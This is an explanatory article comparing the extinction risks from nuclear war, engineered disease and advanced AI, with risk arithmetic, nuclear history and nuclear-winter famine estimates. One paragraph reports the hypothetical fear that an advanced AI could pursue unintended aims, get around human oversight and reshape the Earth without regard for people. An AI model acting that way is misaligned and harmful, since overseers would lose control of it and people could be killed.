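# Nuclear, biological and AI threats to human survival: why global annihilation became possible, and how the dangers compare

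## What the three dangers are, and what counts as annihilation

Nuclear war, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are three human-made dangers that researchers study as possible causes of human extinction. All three are new by historical standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity had probably faced no significant threat to its survival before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from very rare asteroid or comet strikes. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But many leading researchers think extinction through AI is highly unlikely, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research.

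Comparing the dangers means answering four questions. What can people do now that they could not do a century ago? Which dangers could kill everyone, and which would leave survivors, perhaps billions of them? Could only a few governments set one off, or could a laboratory or a single person do it too? What holds back those who could? A danger can look worst on one question and mild on another. Only nine governments own nuclear weapons, for instance, while falling costs and simpler equipment are increasing the number of people who might one day make a dangerous pathogen.

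### Nuclear arsenals, biological weapons and advanced AI

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one weapon can destroy much of a city. The world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 are on missiles or at bomber bases, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those are on high alert, ready for launch at short notice. Nearly all the weapons on alert are Russian or American. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally at the Federation of American Scientists, divides the same total by country.

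| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

These are estimates, and some are much firmer than others. Governments keep the true numbers secret, so analysts work from satellite images, visible missile forces and the amount of plutonium and enriched uranium each state has probably made. For North Korea, they infer about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. Analysts could once partly check the Russian and American figures against declarations the two governments exchanged under the New START treaty, but the treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

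The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986, with most of the cuts in the 1990s. It is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), expects the overall total to start rising too. But the number of warheads is a poor guide to how many people a nuclear war would kill. That would depend on the targets, and on how far smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun and ruined harvests, an effect called nuclear winter.

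A biological weapon is a microbe, such as a bacterium or virus, that someone releases to cause disease. Anthrax, which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn into a weapon, hardly ever spreads from person to person. The agents that matter for human survival are the contagious ones. A nuclear warhead explodes once, but each victim of a contagious agent can infect others, so the final toll may bear no relation to the amount released.

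There is no table of stockpiles for biological weapons. States have agreed under the Biological Weapons Convention not to develop or use them, so no government would openly declare an arsenal. Leading states ran large programmes in the past, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it conceivable that some are doing so in secret today. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could by itself cause human extinction, but he reports a common worry among researchers that biotechnology could produce agents more dangerous than any in nature.

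Artificial intelligence is harder to describe as a danger because it could be either a tool or an agent with its own aims. People could use AI systems to wage war more effectively, or to speed up research in fields such as biology faster than anyone can govern the results. But an AI system, unlike a warhead or a virus, could also form plans. The fear is that it would plan and act with more than human skill, pursue aims its makers did not intend, and perhaps try to get around human oversight. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system that remakes the Earth's environment for its own purposes and is indifferent to whether people survive. Of the routes from AI to disaster, he finds this loss of control the most discussed and the one that researchers link most directly to extinction.

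AI's role as a tool also blurs the lines between the three dangers. Kristensen and Korda report that AI is already used in the command and communication systems of nuclear forces. Analysts assume that it mostly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and plays no part in launch decisions. But if an AI system did help to start a nuclear war, or taught a terrorist to make a pathogen, one analyst might count the deaths under AI and another under nuclear war or disease. Their rankings of the dangers could then differ even though they agreed on every fact.

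### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every human being, though philosophers have found hard cases. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the end of human life on Earth should not count as an existential catastrophe if people, or successors relevantly like them, were thriving on other planets. The simple definition is usually good enough for the dangers of this century.

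Because forecasters need something they can measure, some define extinction as slightly less than the death of everyone. A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. *The extinction tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, stresses that even this threshold is hard to reach, because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war and probably the nuclear winter that followed.

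Existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's original wording covers an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates the loss of potential with a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the catastrophe would be the eruption, even though most of what was worth having was lost long before, when the regime became entrenched.

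Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change one detail and leave a slight chance of escape. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether humanity has now permanently lost its potential. They instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's worth multiplied by its probability. If a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing and the chance of escape is 5 per cent, the regime's arrival cuts the expected value from 100 to 5, which is an existential catastrophe. If the chance of escape later disappears, the fall from 5 to zero is a second one. The new definition matters most for AI, because people might survive under the control of machines with little, but perhaps some, chance of getting free.

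A global catastrophe is generally an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world, but there is no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 per cent of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. The forecasting tournament added a time limit, requiring more than 10 per cent of humanity to die within five years. Perhaps nothing in recorded history meets that standard. The Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

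A war that killed half of humanity, some four billion people, would be a global catastrophe by any of these thresholds. It would not be extinction, because about four billion people would be left, roughly the world's population in the mid-1970s. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors managed to rebuild.

The difference can reverse a ranking of the dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one danger has a 10 per cent chance this century of killing half of humanity and no chance of killing everyone, while another has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 400 million deaths from the first danger (a tenth of four billion) and 80 million from the second. The first is five times as bad by expected deaths, but only the second could cause extinction. Real forecasts also show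 a gap between the two outcomes. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 but a 6 per cent chance of extinction.

Which measure should govern policy is partly a moral question. Extinction would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones from existing, so people who give great weight to future lives will consider the death of everyone far more than twice as bad as the death of half. Most people do not seem to reason this way. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports surveys of about 2,500 members of the public and students in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted to prevent extinction, but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover.

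Some scholars object to the wider category. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, traces it to the beliefs that a future of maximal technology could hold vast amounts of value, that failing to realise this value would be a catastrophe, and that people now alive have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the threshold needlessly high and so demoted history's mass violence to a lesser class, though Bostrom did write that a recoverable disaster may still be extremely horrible. The first objection is harder to answer, because judging whether humanity has lost its "potential" requires some view of what a good future contains. It has much less force against the other two measures, because people can count deaths or check whether anyone is left without sharing Bostrom's hopes for the future.

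### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, for example with submarines that could still fire nuclear missiles after their home country had been destroyed. When two enemies can each destroy the other even after being struck first, strategists call this mutual assured destruction. Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for example by stockpiling a vaccine that would limit an epidemic.

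Both methods work by influencing someone's decision, so neither can deter an accident. Some tools of denial are still useful when deterrence fails or never applied, whereas a threat of revenge is not. A vaccine, for example, protects people whether a germ escaped from a laboratory or a terrorist released it.

### From a yearly risk to a century's risk

Some analysts give the chance of a disaster per year and others per century, and the two are easy to confuse. Let p be the chance that the disaster happens in any one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through two in a row is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster in that time is whatever remains:

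1 − (1 − p)^n

If the risk of disaster is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a century without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster in a century is therefore about 63 per cent, and the chance passes 50 per cent after 69 years. Adding 1 per cent a hundred times would wrongly give 100 per cent, because it counts futures with two or more disasters more than once.

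For very small risks the shortcut of adding does little harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, drawn from the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that natural events such as eruptions and impacts have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. Over a century that comes to less than about 1 in 8,700. (Another researcher whom he cites warns that the record of early humans may not carry over to a civilisation with fragilities of its own.)

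The formula assumes that the risk stays the same and that surviving one year gives no information about the risk in the next. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If a risk begins at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, as it might while defences improve, the total over the century is about 18 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if it stays constant. Uncertainty about the size of the risk also lowers the total. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent a year. The chance of disaster this year is then 1 per cent, but the chance over the century is about 43 per cent, because in half of the cases there is no danger at all.

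Analysts also convert total risks into yearly ones. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a study of the tournament's data, does this with the formula 1 − (1 − P)^(1/78), where P is the total risk and 78 is the number of years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. The experts' 6 per cent for extinction becomes about 0.08 per cent a year, or roughly 1 in 1,260. That figure is an average, and it would be the same if nearly all the danger fell within a single decade.

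## Why one event can now reach every human population at once

Estimating a yearly risk of extinction means treating humanity as a single unit that either survives the year or does not. This would have been a poor description for most of history, because people lived in groups with little or no contact, and a disaster that wiped out one group left others untouched and often unaware of it. The argument that the danger is new starts from the claim that a single event can now harm all these groups at once.

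The statement that destructive capacity now reaches every group can mean that the harm from one event may reach everyone, as when radioactive dust circles the globe, or that everyone may gain the means of doing great harm, as could happen with engineered pathogens. These are separate matters, since a hydrogen bomb that only a few governments own can threaten people on every continent, while a rifle that almost anyone can get threatens only those within range. The argument about separate groups concerns how far the harm extends, whoever causes it.

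### What used to limit a disaster

Before 1945 the energy for killing came from muscle, fire and chemical explosives. An army could destroy a city, but it had to get there first, and meanwhile most other cities were safe from it. Disease could kill more people than any army, but it travelled only as fast as its carriers, and some populations had no contact with the rest of the world.

These limits applied to the Black Death. It spread only as fast as ships, pack animals, and the rats and fleas that travelled with them. No trade route crossed the Atlantic in the fourteenth century, so the plague did not reach the Americas. It did not reach Australia either.

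After 1492, ships removed one of the limits, and European colonists brought diseases to the Americas that the people there had never encountered. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that these diseases killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. Many societies ended. Nothing comparable happened in Europe, Asia and Africa, where the diseases were long established and many adults had already survived them. The case also complicates the idea that isolation protects a population, because isolation had spared the Americas the Black Death but left their people without immunity to the diseases that colonists later brought.

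### How the limits gave way

The first change was in how much energy a weapon could release. A chemical explosive releases energy from the bonds between atoms, whereas a nuclear weapon releases it from inside the nucleus, where there is far more. Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, put the mass that turned into energy over Hiroshima at about one gram, equivalent to 12,500 tons of TNT. Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, get much of their energy by fusing light nuclei and can be far more powerful. According to Torres (2023), in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, the Hiroshima bomb was more than 2,000 times larger than any bomb previously used in war, and the largest thermonuclear weapon ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, was about 3,300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Together, these increases amount to a factor of more than six million in less than two decades.

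The American arsenal also grew, from about 7,000 weapons in 1958 to about 20,000 in 1960 (Mian and Pelopidas 2022, *Producing Collapse*). In 1961 the White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how many people their war plan would kill. They answered 600 million within six months, not counting any Americans killed in Soviet retaliation. That was about a fifth of the world's population at the time, the same share that the Black Death killed.

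Missiles removed the protection of distance. Intercontinental missiles entered service at the end of the 1950s. Mian and Pelopidas give them a typical range of about 10,000 kilometres and an average speed of about 25,000 kilometres an hour, so a flight of that length takes about 24 minutes. A bomber flying at less than 1,000 kilometres an hour needs more than ten hours to cover the same distance. Columbus took about five weeks to sail from the Canary Islands to the Caribbean.

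The atmosphere has always connected every population, but until recently people could not seriously damage it. Nuclear explosions can spread radioactive dust through it, and smoke from burning cities might cause a nuclear winter. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that a disease that once threatened only one region could spread much further through modern travel. Digital networks can carry a faulty update or malicious program to computers in most countries within hours. Whether this could kill many people depends on what those computers control.

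An event can reach everyone without killing everyone. Schell cites a 1975 US National Academy of Sciences estimate of the worldwide fallout from a 10,000-megaton war. Over 20 to 30 years, each person in the Northern Hemisphere would receive a dose of about four rems (a unit of radiation exposure), and each person in the Southern Hemisphere about a third of that. The predicted rise in the cancer death rate was 2 per cent.

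### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose there are ten separate societies, each with a 5 per cent chance of destruction over some period, and that the fall of one does not change the chance that another falls. The chance that two particular societies both fall is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. The chance that all ten fall is 0.05 to the power of 10, or about one in ten trillion. Local disasters would still be common, since the chance that at least one of the ten falls is about 40 per cent.

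Now add one event that would destroy all ten together. The chance that everyone is lost becomes:

P(all) = q + (1 − q)p^N

P(all) is the probability that every society is destroyed, q is the probability of the shared event, p is the probability that separate causes destroy a given society, and N is the number of societies. The first term covers cases where the shared event happens, and the second covers cases where it does not but separate causes destroy all N societies.

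If q is 0.1 per cent, P(all) is also almost exactly 0.1 per cent. The shared event is about ten billion times as likely to destroy all ten societies as ten separate failures are. The separate failures would match it only if each society faced roughly an even chance of destruction, because 0.5 to the power of 10 is about 0.1 per cent.

The formula also shows which precautions help. Halving p makes the second term about a thousand times smaller and leaves the total practically unchanged. Having twenty societies instead of ten does no good either, if the shared event would destroy all twenty. Only a lower q makes a difference. (If more people acquire the means to start such an event, q goes up.)

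Real societies were never fully independent. Neighbours shared droughts, trade and germs, so the chance that all societies would fail together was higher than the figure obtained by multiplying their separate chances of failure. That chance still stayed low as long as some groups were out of reach.

It would be hard to detect q in the record of past collapses. The expected number of societies lost in the example is 0.50 without the shared event and about 0.51 with it, so until the event happened, a world with a real chance of losing everyone would look almost exactly like a world with none. How long humanity has survived is better evidence, but only about dangers that existed during that time.

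### What long survival shows about natural risks

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used that evidence to set an upper bound on natural extinction risk, the 1 in 870,000 a year that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, so a rate that high is very hard to believe.

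To find which extinction rates are too high to be plausible, the study compared each possible rate with a very low rate of 1 in 100 million a year. Its strictest test ruled out a rate only if it made humanity's survival a million times less likely than the low rate did. A looser test set the threshold at ten times. The study also repeated the calculation for the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old. The last column below converts the yearly bounds into bounds for a century.

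| Record of survival | Survival less likely by a factor of | Highest yearly risk | Highest risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 million | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

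One objection is that only survivors can ask the question. If science takes a long time to develop, every species that studies its own past will find a long one, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long early humans needed to become capable of such research. When the change depended on a single chance step, the bounds moved by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that survived to do this research would mostly be those that developed the ability early, and they would find a short past.

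The bounds would not hold if humans needed a nearly fixed period of almost 200,000 years before science was possible. The three researchers find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in some African communities more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Other evidence also fits the bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in six million years. One estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which is more often than three of the four bounds in the table would allow if each eruption killed everybody. But there is little sign that the biggest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, brought humanity close to extinction.

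None of this covers dangers that people have created, or natural ones that they have made worse. For example, a country could now mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. To show how easily human-made risk could exceed natural risk, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. Kennedy's estimate was one politician's judgement about an exceptional year, and the one in a thousand is only an illustration, so the calculation does not establish the size of the new risk. It does show that even a small chance of extinction per war could outweigh the risk from all natural hazards.

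### Trial and error needs survivors

People have learned to manage most dangers by suffering from them. Bostrom lists dangerous animals, poisonous foods, epidemics, the Chernobyl accident and both world wars among the experiences that shaped human attitudes to risk. Survivors of each could work out what had gone wrong and try something else, but nobody could do that after an event that killed everyone. Bostrom concludes that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for such dangers. People have to act on foresight and accept the burdens of prevention before any such disaster has happened.

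Societies can also learn without anyone understanding the lesson. When a society collapsed because it farmed badly or picked wars it could not win, others with different habits survived, and some took over its land. Over centuries, this eliminated some dangerous ways of living, but only because the collapses were local. A global event would destroy careful societies along with reckless ones, so being careful at home would give a society no advantage. Bostrom adds that markets may provide too little protection against such risks, because a country that reduces them also protects everyone else without being paid for it.

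People can still learn from accidents and near misses, as long as they hear about them. Mian and Pelopidas describe a French Mirage IV bomber that once took off carrying a nuclear weapon because of a technical failure. Admiral Jean Philippon, a chief of staff to President de Gaulle, admitted in his memoirs that he never told the president, because it would have looked like a serious loss of control.

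### How people came to see the danger

The fear that physicists might destroy the planet is older than the atomic bomb. In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2023) traces it to the discovery that radioactive decay turns one element into another, which led to worries about a "planetary chain reaction". In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to start a runaway fusion reaction and burn the whole atmosphere. According to Mian and Pelopidas, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on bomb design at Los Alamos, called this a terrible possibility, while Hans Bethe, the head of theory there, thought it incredibly unlikely. On the eve of the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether it would happen, apparently as a joke.

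Three scientists from the bomb project, including Teller, wrote up the calculation in 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602. They examined whether a patch of burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. In hot enough air, nitrogen nuclei can collide, react and release energy. But much of that energy passes to electrons, which radiate it away, and because air is transparent, the radiation escapes without heating the next layer. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that the losses exceed the gains at any starting temperature. The scientists got this result even with assumptions that exaggerated the danger, though they thought the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable. Bostrom still counts the first test as the first man-made existential risk, because he judges a risk by what people know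 at the time.

That scare was about a single explosion. The idea that a war with many bombs might kill everyone took longer to spread, and Torres argues that almost nobody linked Hiroshima with human extinction at the time. People saw the atomic bomb as a much more powerful weapon for states to use against each other. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did warn that "we shall all perish" unless mankind found some common sense, in an article he began between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the worst outcome he described was a world of small farming communities living as people had in the Dark Ages.

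Torres is probably right about the general public, but there were several exceptions. In March 1946 the critic Lewis Mumford wrote in a popular magazine that the acts of those in power would lead eventually to "the destruction of mankind". LA-602 noted that even a reaction that soon died out might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines 1947), written at Los Alamos, estimated how many atomic bombs such pollution would take. In 1949 a minority of the scientists advising the US government on the hydrogen bomb called its very existence a danger to humanity as a whole. Schell goes too far the other way when he writes that thoughtful people everywhere saw the possibility of extinction as soon as they learned of the bomb, since Russell, for example, pictured survivors.

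Torres dates the wider change to 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Physicists expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was about 15. The explosion threw up some ten million tons of pulverised coral coated with radioactive material, and fallout covered about 7,000 square miles of ocean. It fell like sleet on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the boat's radio operator later died. Scientists then found traces of fallout in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and Europe. Blast and fire had always been local, however large the bomb, but fallout could endanger people far from the target.

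By the end of 1954 Bertrand Russell had changed his mind, and he told a BBC radio audience of six or seven million that a war with hydrogen bombs might well end the human race. He then asked Albert Einstein to sign a joint statement, and Einstein agreed in a letter written days before he died. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto (1955), which nine scientists also signed, warned of "universal death" if many hydrogen bombs were used. Some officials had similar fears. In 1958 General Robert Cutler, President Eisenhower's national security assistant, reported that a recent war game had involved 7,000 megatons and that such an exchange might extinguish life on the planet. Mian and Pelopidas point out that within two years the American arsenal held almost three times that much.

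To describe this change, the German philosopher Günther Anders divided history into three periods in 1956. In the first, all human beings are mortal. In the second, which began with the Holocaust, all human beings are killable. In the third, which began with thermonuclear weapons, humankind as a whole is killable. He also thought that people had become able to produce a catastrophe they could not imagine, and he contrasted them with ordinary utopians, who imagine a world they cannot build.

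By 1982 there were about 50,000 warheads in the world. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell drew on studies of their environmental effects. He warned that, besides producing fallout, explosions would damage the ozone layer, and the extra ultraviolet light could blind animals, scorch crops and kill the tiny organisms on which ocean life depends. These effects would interact in ways that nobody could predict. Schell concluded, as much from that ignorance as from the known effects, that a full-scale nuclear war could cause extinction. He wrote that it would be a misrepresentation either to call extinction certain or to rule it out.

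Schell's next step is weaker. He argued that the stake is infinite, that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, and that people must therefore treat the possibility of extinction as a certainty. Van Munster and Sylvest (2021) report in *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* that the political scientist Joseph Nye called this a verbal sleight of hand. Nye had a point. If every chance of extinction counted the same, cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would achieve nothing, and any policy with the slightest chance of ending in extinction would be as bad as the worst. Schell's more modest claim, that nobody gets a second try after extinction, does not depend on the stake being infinite.

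### Whether it was possible before, and whether it is possible now

Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear weapons, said in an interview with Baker in *Being Human in a Nuclearized World* that humans could already have destroyed themselves before the nuclear age, though conventional war would have taken much longer. Bostrom disagrees, at least about the likelihood, and counts a conventional world war among the disasters from which humanity could eventually recover.

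Pelopidas is right in a narrow sense, since no law of nature would have stopped people with swords or rifles from killing one another down to the last few. But they would have had to keep at it for years or decades, on every continent and island, while their own numbers and supplies shrank, and they could have lost the war or the will to go on at any point. In a nuclear war, most of the killing could follow from orders given in a single day. Pelopidas himself thinks this difference in speed is what matters, because a slow war leaves leaders time to calm a crisis. Nuclear weapons are new in how quickly, and after how few decisions, they could put everyone in danger.

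Some researchers also doubt that any existing weapon could kill everyone. Torres reads the most recent research as suggesting that even an all-out thermonuclear war would leave survivors, and points to people living in Siberia, Antarctica, the Amazon rainforest and the middle of the Pacific. Torres thinks Russell and Einstein were right to worry, given the science of their day, but that the fear of total extinction turned out to be overblown, and that the same may prove true of AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh also considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach nearly everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or have children. He finds it more realistic that one disaster would set off others, or strike while people were struggling with another.

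This doubt affects the meaning of q in the formula, which is the chance of an event that leaves nobody alive. That may be much smaller than the chance of an event that harms everybody. Suppose a worldwide disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that each of ten societies would then have a separate 90 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all ten die out is 0.01 × 0.9^10, or about 0.35 per cent. Now suppose that one of the ten is a remote island with stored food and only a 10 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all ten die out falls to about 0.04 per cent, a ninth of what it was, though the number of deaths would hardly change.

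A remote island could help people survive because a disaster elsewhere might not reach it. Soot and fallout drift with the wind, and a virus needs someone to carry it, but an enemy looking for survivors could attack the island deliberately.

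## How a nuclear war could kill far beyond its targets

Nuclear explosions kill people nearby through blast, heat and radiation, but the highest death estimates are for hunger, much of it in countries that no bomb would hit. Those estimates depend on a chain of events: explosions set cities on fire, soot from the fires rises above the weather and blocks sunlight, the land cools, and harvests fail.

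The US Congress ordered a review of the whole chain, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found that every step adds uncertainty, and judged it greatest near the two ends, in how cities would burn and in how ecosystems, economies and people would respond.

### From explosions to soot

Blast and heat are the best-measured part of the chain, because governments have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear weapons in tests. Those tests took place in deserts, on islands, high in the air or underground, so only Hiroshima and Nagasaki show what happens to a city. Official American assessments have covered only "prompt military effects" such as blast and local fallout, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

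Fires are harder to predict. The flash can ignite material kilometres away, and the shock wave can then blow out the flames or leave smouldering rubble that starts new ones. At Hiroshima the fires merged into a firestorm, in which rising hot air pulls in wind from all sides. By one estimate, the firestorm released ten times as much energy as the bomb. Nagasaki also burned, but no true firestorm formed there.

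Researchers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The amount that reaches the upper atmosphere is the product of five numbers: the area that burns, the weight of burnable material per square metre, the share of that material that burns, the soot produced per kilogram burnt, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. Overestimating any one of these tenfold makes the result ten times too high.

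Suppose that 100 bombs each burn 12 square kilometres, roughly the area that burned at Hiroshima, and that all the fuel there burns and 2 per cent of it turns into soot. The fires would make about 3.8 Tg of soot if each square metre held 160 kilograms of fuel, but only about 0.24 Tg if it held 10 kilograms. Both fuel figures come from published studies of the same imaginary war.

The height soot reaches matters as much as its quantity. Rain and snow wash soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot there can last for years. Sunlight also heats the black particles, which warm the air around them and rise further. Satellites recorded this in 2017, when smoke from wildfires in western Canada climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months and stayed detectable for more than eight months. The smoke disappeared faster than a standard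 model predicted, because the model left out chemical reactions that destroy part of it. Wildfires are only a small-scale test, since the biggest recent ones sent up at most about 0.02 Tg of soot, while the smallest war in most studies of nuclear winter involves 5 Tg.

### The dispute over how much soot would rise

In 2007 the climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues studied a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. They added about 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) of soot to the upper atmosphere in a climate model and found years of serious cooling. Later researchers have used this scenario as a standard test.

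A team at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, disagreed. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) modelled the fireball and the fires instead of assuming how much soot would reach a given height. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, so the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. Any significant effect on global temperature was much smaller than in earlier studies and ended within five years.

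Reisner's team also tried placing 5 Tg of soot directly between 9 and 13 kilometres up, and their results then resembled those of the earlier studies. The two groups therefore roughly agree about what that much soot would do at that height, but disagree about whether it would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares their work, attributes the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire each group expected.

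Much of this depends on how much fuel a city contains. Reisner's Los Alamos team assumed about 10 kilograms per square metre and argued that Indian and Pakistani cities, which are largely concrete, would not burn as Hiroshima did. Robock's group thinks modern cities contain far more fuel. In a later exchange with Robock, the Los Alamos team added that its model probably overestimated the soot from each kilogram of fuel by a factor of 10 to 100, so the real effect would be even smaller.

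*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), by another group, tested the same war with different models, assuming either 10 or 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre. With 10 kilograms, the fires had no global effect because their soot stayed low and soon washed out. According to a summary by ZME Science, fires in dense city centres could cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs would do little.

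The dispute is therefore partly about the fuel in cities, which people could measure. The National Academies committee found that researchers know much less about this fuel than about the fuel in forests, and it called for better maps. It did no modelling of its own and did not say which group was right. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

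Reisner's result is a good reason to doubt that a hundred small bombs would cause a nuclear winter. It is much less informative about a war with thousands of bombs, each several times as powerful, because such a war would burn a far larger area. Even if only a small share of the soot rose high enough, the total could be large.

### How many people might starve

The best-known estimate of the famine comes from a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, led by climate scientists at Rutgers University. The researchers put six amounts of soot into a climate model, without modelling the fires that would produce it. They then used the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight to drive a model of maize, rice, soybean and wheat harvests. A third model estimated the sea fish catch. From these results they worked out how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, once stored food had run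 out.

Five of the scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, Russia fights the United States and its allies, and 4,400 weapons hit cities in seven countries, including China.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
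| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

In the largest war, farmland cools by nearly 15 °C on average at the worst point, and the four crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years later. The 5.34 billion people without food are about 80 per cent of the study's 2010 population of 6.7 billion. With 5 Tg of soot, farmland cools by up to 1.5 °C and crop calories fall by 7 per cent, which would still be a bigger drop than any since world records began in 1961.

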